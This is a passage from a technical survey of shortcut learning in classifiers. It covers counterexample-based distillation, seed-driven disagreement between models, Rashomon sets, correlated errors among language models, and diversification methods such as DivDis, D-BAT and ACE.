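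Here the missing information came mainly from what the language model knew about X-rays, but the procedure also used labelled mismatched cases, because the researchers chose their settings using 100 validation patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. The test set was equally small, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### Having a teacher reject counterexamples

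Naming the shortcut is impossible if nobody has noticed it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use the classifier itself to bring the shortcut to light. Their method, *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD), has four steps:

1. An image generator alters a training picture as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
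2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data.

One of their tasks is to recognise smiling faces in pictures with a watermark, which is usually darker when the person smiles. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the generator may darken the watermark and leave the mouth alone. The teacher sees that the person is still not smiling and rejects the change. This produces an unsmiling face with a dark watermark, the kind of mismatched example that the source data lacked. The teacher only needs to recognise a smile and does not have to suspect the watermark beforehand.

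The method creates its own mismatched examples, so it can work even when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label. Bender and colleagues found that it worked under these conditions on the watermark task and on a synthetic task, in which the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square and ignore the brightness of the background.

The method depends on the teacher's knowledge. On the squares task, a teacher that accepted and rejected pictures at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so extra pictures alone did not account for the gain. A human teacher improved the classifier, but the researchers tested human teaching only on this simple task. In most of their experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. That is convenient for research, but a developer with such data could train the classifier on it directly.

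Accuracy also depends on the generator. On the squares task, it stayed at 51.1% with one alternative generator but rose to 94.5% with the researchers' preferred one. If a generator never changes the shortcut, the teacher has nothing useful to reject.

### How the remedies compare on small datasets

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five remedies on nine datasets. Eight of the datasets had 800 training images each, with only eight in the smallest group. RR-ClArC, one of the five remedies, resembles reliance shaping in that it penalises sensitivity to a direction representing the shortcut. CFKD received no group labels, while the other methods received correct ones. The table gives *average group accuracy*, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, for five of the datasets.

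| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

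CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. On the tumour task in the table, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images but could not work out why CFKD had failed.

The ranking should be read with some caution because both researchers also helped to develop CFKD. Its teacher was again a network trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods did not have. DFR had to refit the network's last layer on pictures the network had already seen. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of these pictures correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. On the follicle data, where DFR had 372 pictures and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, average group accuracy rose by ten points. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks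 that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

The study is more informative about practical obstacles. The researchers tried to obtain group labels automatically by clustering images by which parts had influenced the network's answer. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and even for those they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. In one case the clusters reflected a black bar across some images instead of the shortcut under study, and in another they reflected the background colour behind the faces. Choosing between trained models was equally unreliable because most validation sets had two images in the smallest group, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

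### Where the missing information comes from

The labelled cow and camel pictures could have come from a user who wanted to sort animals or from one who wanted to sort landscapes. A training method that uses only these data works the same way for both users, so it cannot reliably give each the right model. Better optimisation does not help, and a preference for complicated rules would favour a different user.

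Some other information has to distinguish the two users. It can be a few labelled mismatched pictures, which would let DFR refit the model's last layer, a set of paired pictures that shows which cue to ignore, or a teacher who knows what a smile looks like. These sources differ in how much work they take and in what someone must know in advance. Reliance shaping needs a person or another model to identify the shortcut. CFKD does not, but in the reproducibility study it generated four altered pictures for each training and validation image, or 4,000 judgments for a dataset of 1,000. Training several models to differ can reveal the competing rules first, so that the user is asked only about inputs on which the models disagree.

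## When do models trained on the same data disagree?

A developer can compare two models without any labels, by running both on target inputs and counting how often their answers differ. If each input has exactly one right answer, at least one model is wrong wherever they differ. Their error rates, e₁ and e₂, therefore add up to at least the share d of inputs on which they disagree:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

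If two models disagree on 30% of inputs, their error rates sum to at least 30%, so at least one is wrong on 15% or more. The disagreement rate does not show which one. This reasoning assumes each input has a single right answer, but two people who weigh competing values differently may want different answers to the same request.

Agreement gives no such guarantee. Two classifiers that both rely on the background will both call a cow on sand a camel. They never disagree, and they are wrong on every mismatched input. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem with pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. They define *false agreement* as the case in which both models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate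 of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, they will wrongly agree on 0.5% of false claims. If the first model also makes every error the second makes, they will wrongly agree on 5%. The models' accuracies are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them alone to judge how reliable agreement is.

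### Same training, different random seed

The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. They then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which adds defects such as blur or pixelation to the same pictures. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on the damaged ones.

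The spread depended on the defect, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. A larger network with more pretraining was more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast.

Another of their experiments measured how much models relied on the association between gender and occupation as a shortcut. The researchers pretrained five copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to, which gave 100 models. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The stress test used sentences whose wording determines the answer regardless of the pronoun's gender. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation in the United States, and it ranged from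 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Models that relied more on gender were hardly more accurate on the ordinary tests. A model could therefore fit the data with or without the stereotype, which makes this underspecification rather than a structural failure.

### One hundred runs of BERT

The most detailed study of this kind is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary MultiNLI sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

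A common shortcut on this task is to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. HANS, a test set built to expose such shortcuts, contains some sentence pairs where this rule is right and others where it is wrong. The runs averaged 96% accuracy on the word-overlap pairs where the rule is right. The table shows percentage accuracy on some of the pairs where it is wrong, for which guessing would score 50%.

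| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

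The first row shows why comparing runs can be useful. Some runs followed the shortcut every time, while others often did not, although their ordinary scores were almost the same. Even the best run got only 66% of these simple sentences right, so none had reliably learned the difference between subject and object.

In the last row, no run scored above 4% on passive sentences, so all 100 models would agree on nearly every such pair and nearly always be wrong. A developer who looked only for disagreement would miss this problem.

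McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the data about equally well, so small chance differences between runs determine which one each run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and the runs that failed on them occupy separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training loss surrounded by settings with higher loss. The two groups therefore seem to have learned different rules, rather than the same rule with different amounts of error.

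D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and varied the pretraining seed as well. Results on HANS again varied between fine-tuning runs and also depended on which pretrained copy each run started from.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians call the collection of all nearly equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. For a loss L, a well-performing reference model f₀ and a small tolerance ε, it is

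R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε}

The definition covers only models of a chosen type, such as decision trees of limited size or networks with a given architecture. The set is far too large to list for neural networks, so researchers work with samples, such as the 100 BERT runs.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same case. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use the term for conflicts on data like the training data, and call differences that appear on other data underspecification. The ResNet-50 copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which are like their training data, yet two copies gave different answers to 16.0% of the pictures on average. At that rate, two equally accurate loan models would disagree about roughly one applicant in six.

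Equally accurate models can also differ in how they treat groups of people. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a CelebA task involving age and wavy hair. Each model first predicted a few attributes that people can understand, then used them to predict the label. All ten had comparable accuracy, but the gap between groups in the share of positive cases the model found ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. A developer can therefore choose a model with a small gap and lose little accuracy. However, the smallest of ten measured gaps will be partly due to luck, so the developer needs to check the chosen model on new data. Disagreements between models in a Rashomon set can also help developers decide which examples a person should label, as discussed in a later section.

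### When separately trained models share a shortcut

Training a second model helped very little on Waterbirds-CC, where the background matches the bird in every training picture. Lee and colleagues trained two models independently and combined them in a plain ensemble, which reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using labelled target pictures to select the better model instead raised this only to 36.0%, a difference of about the size of the measurement error. Both models had evidently learned much the same thing, since a few labels would have been enough to choose the right model if one had learned the birds and the other the backgrounds.

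The simplicity bias described earlier explains this result. A new seed changes where training starts, but the background is still the easier cue. The BERT runs may have varied more because the competing cues were closer in difficulty, or because MultiNLI contains some examples that contradict the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found a few such examples in the ordinary test data. These experiments do not directly test either explanation.

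The figures for disagreement and accuracy also give a minimum for how often two models make the same mistake. A model's errors on inputs where the two disagree cannot exceed d. The rest of its errors must fall where they agree, so

share of inputs with the same wrong answer ≥ average error − d

The table applies this to the image networks and the BERT runs. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. All figures are percentages.

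| Models and test | Disagreement between pairs | Average error that disagreement proves | Actual average error | Same wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 16.0 | 8.0 | 24.1 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 on ObjectNet | 50.9 | 25.5 | 74.1 | 23.2 |
| Larger pretrained network on ObjectNet | 25.3 | 12.7 | 48.0 | 22.7 |
| BERT on ordinary MultiNLI | 6.9 | 3.5 | about 16 | about 9 |

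Disagreement rises sharply on ObjectNet, so it is a sign that the data are unfamiliar. Yet disagreement alone establishes only about a third of the actual error, or less. A low disagreement rate can mislead because copies can make the same mistakes. The larger network's copies disagreed half as often as the ResNet-50 copies, but they still gave the same wrong answer to more than a fifth of the pictures.

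Some shared errors have causes other than shortcuts. All 100 BERT runs misclassified the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary MultiNLI examples. Some of these have doubtful labels, and others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. But in some, the two sentences share many words and the second does not follow from the first, so a model using the word-overlap shortcut would get them wrong.

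### Correlated errors in language models

Language models often give the same wrong answers, even though different companies' models have different training data and architectures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, with questions that were mostly harder to guess, the figures were 42% and 13%.

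Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when both company and architecture differed. Comparing two accurate models is therefore less likely to expose the mistakes they still make.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the problem as a number of independent votes. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 MultiNLI sentence pairs, each of which 100 people had also labelled. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

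k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

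Several other studies from 2026 found similar patterns on different tasks:

- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is about 0.1 to 0.3.
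- **Mathematics.** Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%, so pairwise comparisons can understate how often a whole group fails together.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on how independence is defined and on which models and questions are included. Many models fail on hard questions even if they share no particular flaw. Kohli used disagreement among the human labellers as a measure of difficulty and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on MultiNLI. But two thirds of those sentence pairs had medium or high human disagreement, so some "errors" are only departures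 from the majority view.

Shared errors can come from ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys or missing knowledge, as well as from a shortcut. In Kohli's results, 51% of the mistakes on sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong were incorrect answers that the two sentences contradict each other, which is a sign of a common bias.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models both accept both, they share an error, whichever claim is false. In some comparisons, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove without labels that at least 11% were. The check misses cases in which both models accept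 the false claim and reject the true one, which could happen if they consistently apply the same shortcut.

### Which changes produce useful disagreement

Disagreement between models can help show what a user meant if the models rely on different cues. Changing the seed sometimes produces such models, as with BERT, and sometimes does not, as on Waterbirds-CC. Feng and colleagues compared the attributes that separately trained models predicted for the same pictures, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Between models with different seeds, the average similarity was 0.80 for two similar-looking birds and 0.85 for bobcats and leopards. When the researchers trained the models to differ, these figures fell to 0.61 and 0.16. The data therefore allowed much more varied reasoning than new seeds alone had produced.

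Pretraining can add variation that doesn't appear when every model is fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy. In the pronoun experiment of D'Amour and colleagues, models fine-tuned from the same copy tended to rely on gender to a similar extent. The five pretrained copies also differed by 3.35 points on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. A developer who fine-tunes one downloaded model many times therefore sees only some of the behaviours that the same data can produce.

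Architecture can determine whether the random seed affects which rule a model learns. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six kinds of network were each trained 100 times on artificial data that fitted two rules. Some kinds learned the same rule in every run, while for others, runs differed in which rule they strongly favoured. Comparing runs of a single architecture could therefore wrongly suggest that the data fitted only one rule, when the runs agreed because of the architecture.

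Language models from different makers or with different architectures do not reliably make different errors. On a mixture of tasks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations and found a larger drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

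Their formula explains why the benefit is so small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. Choosing a less accurate partner for variety can easily increase false agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that a useful audit has to measure how the models behave, because company and architecture labels are poor substitutes.

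Changing the training data makes models more likely to disagree if it changes which cues they can use. Different random samples from the same source offer the same cues, so two models trained on them will probably learn the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues changed the available cues in a genetics study, where they predicted the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many of these variants nearly always occur together. Any variant in such a cluster predicts eye pressure about equally well in the original population, although it may have no effect of its own. They built 1,000 models, each using a different selection of one variant per cluster.

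The models performed similarly on British participants, who made up the training data, but varied much more on other participants. A model's rank on British participants barely predicted its rank on the others, with a rank correlation of 0.135. Removing the alternatives had forced the models to use different cues. This was easy because the researchers knew which inputs were interchangeable. It is harder with photographs, which don't come with separate inputs for the bird and the background.

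### Telling a real difference from noise

Some disagreements don't reveal shortcuts. Two models may use the same rule but draw the boundary between classes in slightly different places, so they disagree on borderline cases. For example, exactly half of the BERT runs predicted that studying "tiny little jeweled gears" implies examining decorated gears. Labelling that pair would settle how to treat one doubtful phrase but would not show whether a model understands who did what to whom.

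On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the runs' scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. If the runs had shared one rule and made random errors on individual sentences, all of them would have scored close to that average. Some runs must have resisted the shortcut repeatedly, which suggests a consistent difference between runs.

Small test sets can exaggerate such ranges. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would have been an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited similar test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all its variation was real. The smaller model's best 15% of runs on one set of examples beat the average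 by just 0.09 points on another. A second test set is therefore a simple way to check a difference between runs, because a real one should appear on both sets.

D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the spread in models' scores on a stress test was large compared with the spread on ordinary data, whether ordinary scores failed to predict stress-test scores, and whether some models were consistently better than others. For the last check, they compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if the same errors were randomly distributed among the models. A spread as large as the one between the ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet had a probability of only 0.002 by chance. On ordinary ImageNet pictures the probability was 0.203, so the copies' frequent disagreements there gave no clear sign that any copy was better, though the copies could still have used different, equally accurate rules.

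The checks can also distinguish between results that look alike. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied noticeably in accuracy on two of the skin types in the test data. A similar test suggested that the variation was probably due to chance for one type (p = 0.29) but less likely to be for the other (p = 0.03). The researchers treat these figures as exploratory.

All of these checks need labels, but a developer without labels can still look at which inputs the models disagree on. Disagreements caused by a shortcut should have something in common, such as animals on an unusual background, while those caused by noise should be scattered across unrelated borderline cases. D'Amour and colleagues compared 20 fine-tuned versions of one BERT model this way and found the pattern that explained the largest share of the differences in their sentence-similarity scores, 22% of the variation.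 Sentences at one extreme of this pattern paired "a man" with receptionists or nurses, and "a woman" with mechanics or carpenters. Some versions treated these pairings almost as contradictions, while others did not.

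## How can models be trained to disagree where the data leaves room?

Retraining with a new seed leaves it to chance whether two models rely on different cues. *Diversification* makes the difference part of the training objective. It trains several hypotheses, each a candidate rule held by a separate model or by one output layer (a *head*) of a shared network. All of them must fit the labelled source data, and a penalty applies to each pair whose answers on the unlabelled target data are too much alike:

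minimise Σ (source error of each hypothesis) + λ Σ (target penalty of each pair)

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Nobody has to label the target data or identify the shortcut beforehand. But the target data must contain mismatched inputs, because the competing rules agree on all other inputs.

The share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree is the *mix rate*. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, use one minus this number and call it the spurious ratio. As an example for the whole section, take 100 unlabelled photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with half of the animals on grass and half on sand. The mix rate can still vary:

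| Target photographs | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 25 | 45 |
| Camel on sand | 25 | 45 |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 5 |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 5 |

The developer hopes to get one hypothesis that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the ground. These two hypotheses are the *true pair*. If another pair has a lower penalty, training may move away from the true pair even after reaching it.

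### DivDis: statistically independent answers

Lee and colleagues named their method DivDis, after its two stages, "diversify" and "disambiguate". In the first stage, two or more heads on a shared network learn to give statistically independent answers on the target data, which means that knowing one head's answer to a picture doesn't help predict another's. The second stage, covered in the next section, chooses one of the heads.

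The penalty is the *mutual information* between the two heads' answers, which is zero for independent answers and positive otherwise:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) p₂(b)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of answers. p(a, b) is how often the first head's answer is a while the second's is b, and p₁(a) and p₂(b) are how often each head gives that answer overall. In practice the heads output probabilities, so the program calculates p(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each picture and averaging the products over a batch.

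At a mix rate of 0.5, the true pair gives each of the four combinations on 25 of the 100 photographs. Each head answers "cow" half the time, so independence also predicts 25. The penalty is therefore zero. At a mix rate of 0.1, the heads agree on 90 photographs and the sum becomes

0.9 × log(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37

The penalty is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and its highest possible value for two balanced answers is 0.69. The heads are no worse than before, but the penalty now pushes them away from the concepts they have learned. To bring the penalty back to zero while still giving firm answers, they would have to disagree on 40 more photographs, all of them ordinary pictures of cows on grass or camels on sand.

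A head that always answered "cow" on the target data would also be independent of every other head. DivDis therefore has an optional second penalty, which compares each head's average prediction on the target data with an expected mix of labels, p(y):

minimise Σ (source error) + λ₁ Σ MI + λ₂ Σ KL(average prediction, p(y))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers can set p(y) to the mix of labels in the source data if they expect the target data to have a similar mix. The KL term stops a head from always answering "cow", but not from giving both answers a probability of 50% on every target picture. Such a head has zero mutual information with any other head, and if the classes are balanced, its average prediction matches p(y) exactly.

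Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source pictures and a batch of unlabelled target pictures.
2. Compute each head's error on the source batch.
3. Compute the mutual information of each pair of heads, and the second penalty, on the target batch.
4. Update the shared network and all the heads together to reduce the weighted sum.

A step takes about twice as much time and memory as a step of standard training, mostly because the network processes two batches. In a small test with points on a plane, the two heads first fitted the source labels with similar boundaries. The boundaries began to diverge only after about 100 steps, and eventually one head relied on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical. When Lee and colleagues used 20 heads, each restricted to a straight boundary, the boundaries spread across the whole range that fitted the labels.

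### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time. Theirs is D-BAT, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training". It penalises every target input on which two models agree. For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty on one input is

A = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are now the two models' probabilities for that input. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree, if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. When both are 99% confident in opposite answers, the penalty is 0.02. When they are 99% confident in the same answer, it is 3.9. If the second model hesitates, with 50% for each class, the penalty drops to 0.69.

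D-BAT trains its models one after another:

1. Train a first model on the source data in the standard way, then keep it fixed.
2. Start a second model from random weights.
3. At each step, draw labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and update the second model to reduce its source error plus α times the agreement penalty.
4. Train any further models in the same way, with the penalty averaged over all the earlier models.

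With more than two classes, the method groups together all classes except the one the new model favours, which reduces the problem to two classes. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together, but found it unstable. In a two-dimensional test, joint training produced two fairly complicated boundaries, neither of them the simplest. They want to keep the simplest rule because nobody knows in advance whether it is the shortcut.

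The method comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose some rule is right on both the source and the target data. Because that rule fits the source labels, the first model's error on the target data cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits those labels. Training the second model is an attempt to find the rule that disagrees most with the first. If the first model classifies pictures by the ground and all the target pictures are mismatched, the rule that disagrees with it most is to classify by the animal.

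Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two cues, c and s, each take the value 0 or 1, and both equal the label on all source data. The first model outputs the value of c. The target data contain only inputs on which c and s differ, so the penalty there is lowest when the second model outputs the opposite of c, which is the value of s. On inputs where c and s are equal, the source labels train the second model to output their shared value. The second model therefore learns s.

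This theorem assumes a mix rate of 1, where every picture is mismatched. At a mix rate of 0.1, the true pair gives the same answer for 90 of the 100 photographs and is penalised for all 90. If both models are 99% confident in every answer, the average penalty is about 3.5, compared with 0.02 at a mix rate of 1.

The weight α therefore has to be small enough that the source labels outweigh the pressure to disagree on ordinary pictures. In the experiments, it ranged from one millionth to 1. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for very small values. Large networks can more easily find ways to disagree on the target data without using a new cue, and when the target resembles the source, strong pressure to disagree can make the second model give plainly wrong answers.

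### ACE: disagreement where the heads already differ most

ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") encourages models to disagree on only a chosen share of the target data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, September 2025) presented the method. Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, part-funded the study, and a patent on the method is pending.

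The developer must choose a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 0.1. With two heads and two classes, there are two ways to disagree: the first head answers 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. By default, ACE gives each of these *disagreement groups* half of the bound. A training step then has four parts:

1. For each target input, multiply the heads' probabilities to get the probability of each kind of disagreement.
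2. In each group, select the k inputs with the highest probability, where k is the batch size times the group's share of the bound, rounded down.
3. Treat the group's two answers as if they were correct labels for the selected inputs, and compute both heads' errors on them.
4. Add the usual source error and update both heads together.

Written out, the objective is

minimise source error + Σ over groups g of (λ_g / k_g) Σ [ −log p₁(g₁) − log p₂(g₂) ]

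The inner sum covers only the selected inputs, and g₁ and g₂ are the answers that define the group. With a batch of 64 target pictures and a bound of 0.1, each group contributes three pictures. Each batch has its own selection.

Suppose the first head gives a picture of a cow on sand a 60% probability of being a cow, and the second gives it 45%. The probability that the first answers "cow" and the second "camel" is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. For a cow on grass that both heads call a cow with 95% probability, it is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. ACE would select the cow on sand first and train the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel". If the cow on grass is not among the top three, the target penalty does not affect it. D-BAT would train the heads to disagree on both pictures, most strongly on the cow on grass.

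This procedure can also amplify an accidental difference, so Daniels and colleagues introduce the pressure gradually, raising the bound from zero to its full value over the course of training. They also give the heads definite labels instead of a general pressure to differ, which pushes the heads towards confident answers and moves their boundaries away from dense clusters of similar pictures. They hope that human concepts also divide the data along the gaps between these clusters. By contrast, the target penalty in DivDis does not push an undecided head towards a confident answer.

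The equal division between groups can be wrong. For example, in the Waterbirds-CC target data that Daniels and colleagues used, one kind of mismatched picture is four times as common as the other. For such cases they use a variant that selects the most probable disagreements overall, regardless of group. The equal version did better on balanced datasets and the variant on unbalanced ones, so a developer needs some idea of which kind they have.

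Later sections describe how ACE performed in a game and on tampered measurements.

### The true pair under all three losses

The table gives the target penalty for the true pair in the cow and camel example, assuming that both hypotheses have learned their concepts perfectly and are completely certain. A model that has to give an answer to which it assigns zero probability gets an infinite penalty, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Real networks are never completely certain, so their penalties are large but finite.

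| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE with bound 0.1 | ACE with bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 selects 25 of the 100 photographs for each group. At a mix rate of 0.1, only five in each group are mismatched. The other 20 are ordinary pictures, and the loss trains one head to misclassify each one.

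Daniels and colleagues prove the general conditions for two concepts. The true pair has the lowest possible D-BAT penalty only if the concepts disagree on every target input. For ACE, the bound for each group must not exceed that group's true share. For DivDis, the mix rate must equal the value expected from independent concepts:

r* = P(C₁ = 0) P(C₂ = 1) + P(C₁ = 1) P(C₂ = 0)

C₁ and C₂ are the two concepts' answers. The value of r* is 0.5 when both are balanced, but it can be much lower when one answer is rare. If 10% of target photographs show cows and 10% show grass, r* is 0.18.

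These conditions settle most of a dispute between the two earlier teams. Lee and colleagues argue that opposite predictions are a poor sign of different cues, because a classifier and its reverse disagree on everything yet use the same features of the picture. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong measure, because it is highest when two models always disagree. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional task whose unlabelled points all lie where the horizontal and vertical boundaries give opposite answers. With the horizontal boundary fixed, maximising disagreement recovers the vertical one, while minimising mutual information leads to a diagonal that mixes both coordinates.

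Their example has a mix rate of 1, whereas the target points in Lee and colleagues' version cover all four quadrants, for a mix rate of 0.5. Each team is right about its own target data. Reversed classifiers are also less of a worry than they seem, because they would fail on the source labels. To reverse its answers on the target data alone, a network would have to tell the two datasets apart. The section on when forced disagreement fails discusses whether networks do this and how much the wrong mix reduces accuracy.

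The true pair must have a low penalty, but that does not guarantee that training will find it. Standard training has no target penalty, so the true pair meets this condition trivially, yet training can still return two copies of one rule. ACE with a low bound has a milder form of this problem. At a mix rate of 0.5 and a bound of 0.1, the heads need to disagree on only ten of the 50 mismatched photographs. Two heads that both followed the ground on the other 40 would also have zero penalty. A safely low bound therefore provides less information about where the concepts differ.

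### Comparing what the models are sensitive to

Models can also be made to differ in what changes their answers, instead of in the answers themselves. A model's *input gradient* at a picture shows how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) introduced a method that pushes the gradients of different models towards being perpendicular, so that a change that affects one model leaves the others unmoved. In the later version by Teney and colleagues, the penalty for two models at a training picture is

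cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and one when they point in the same or opposite directions. The method compares the gradients on the source pictures, so it does not need target inputs on which the models disagree.

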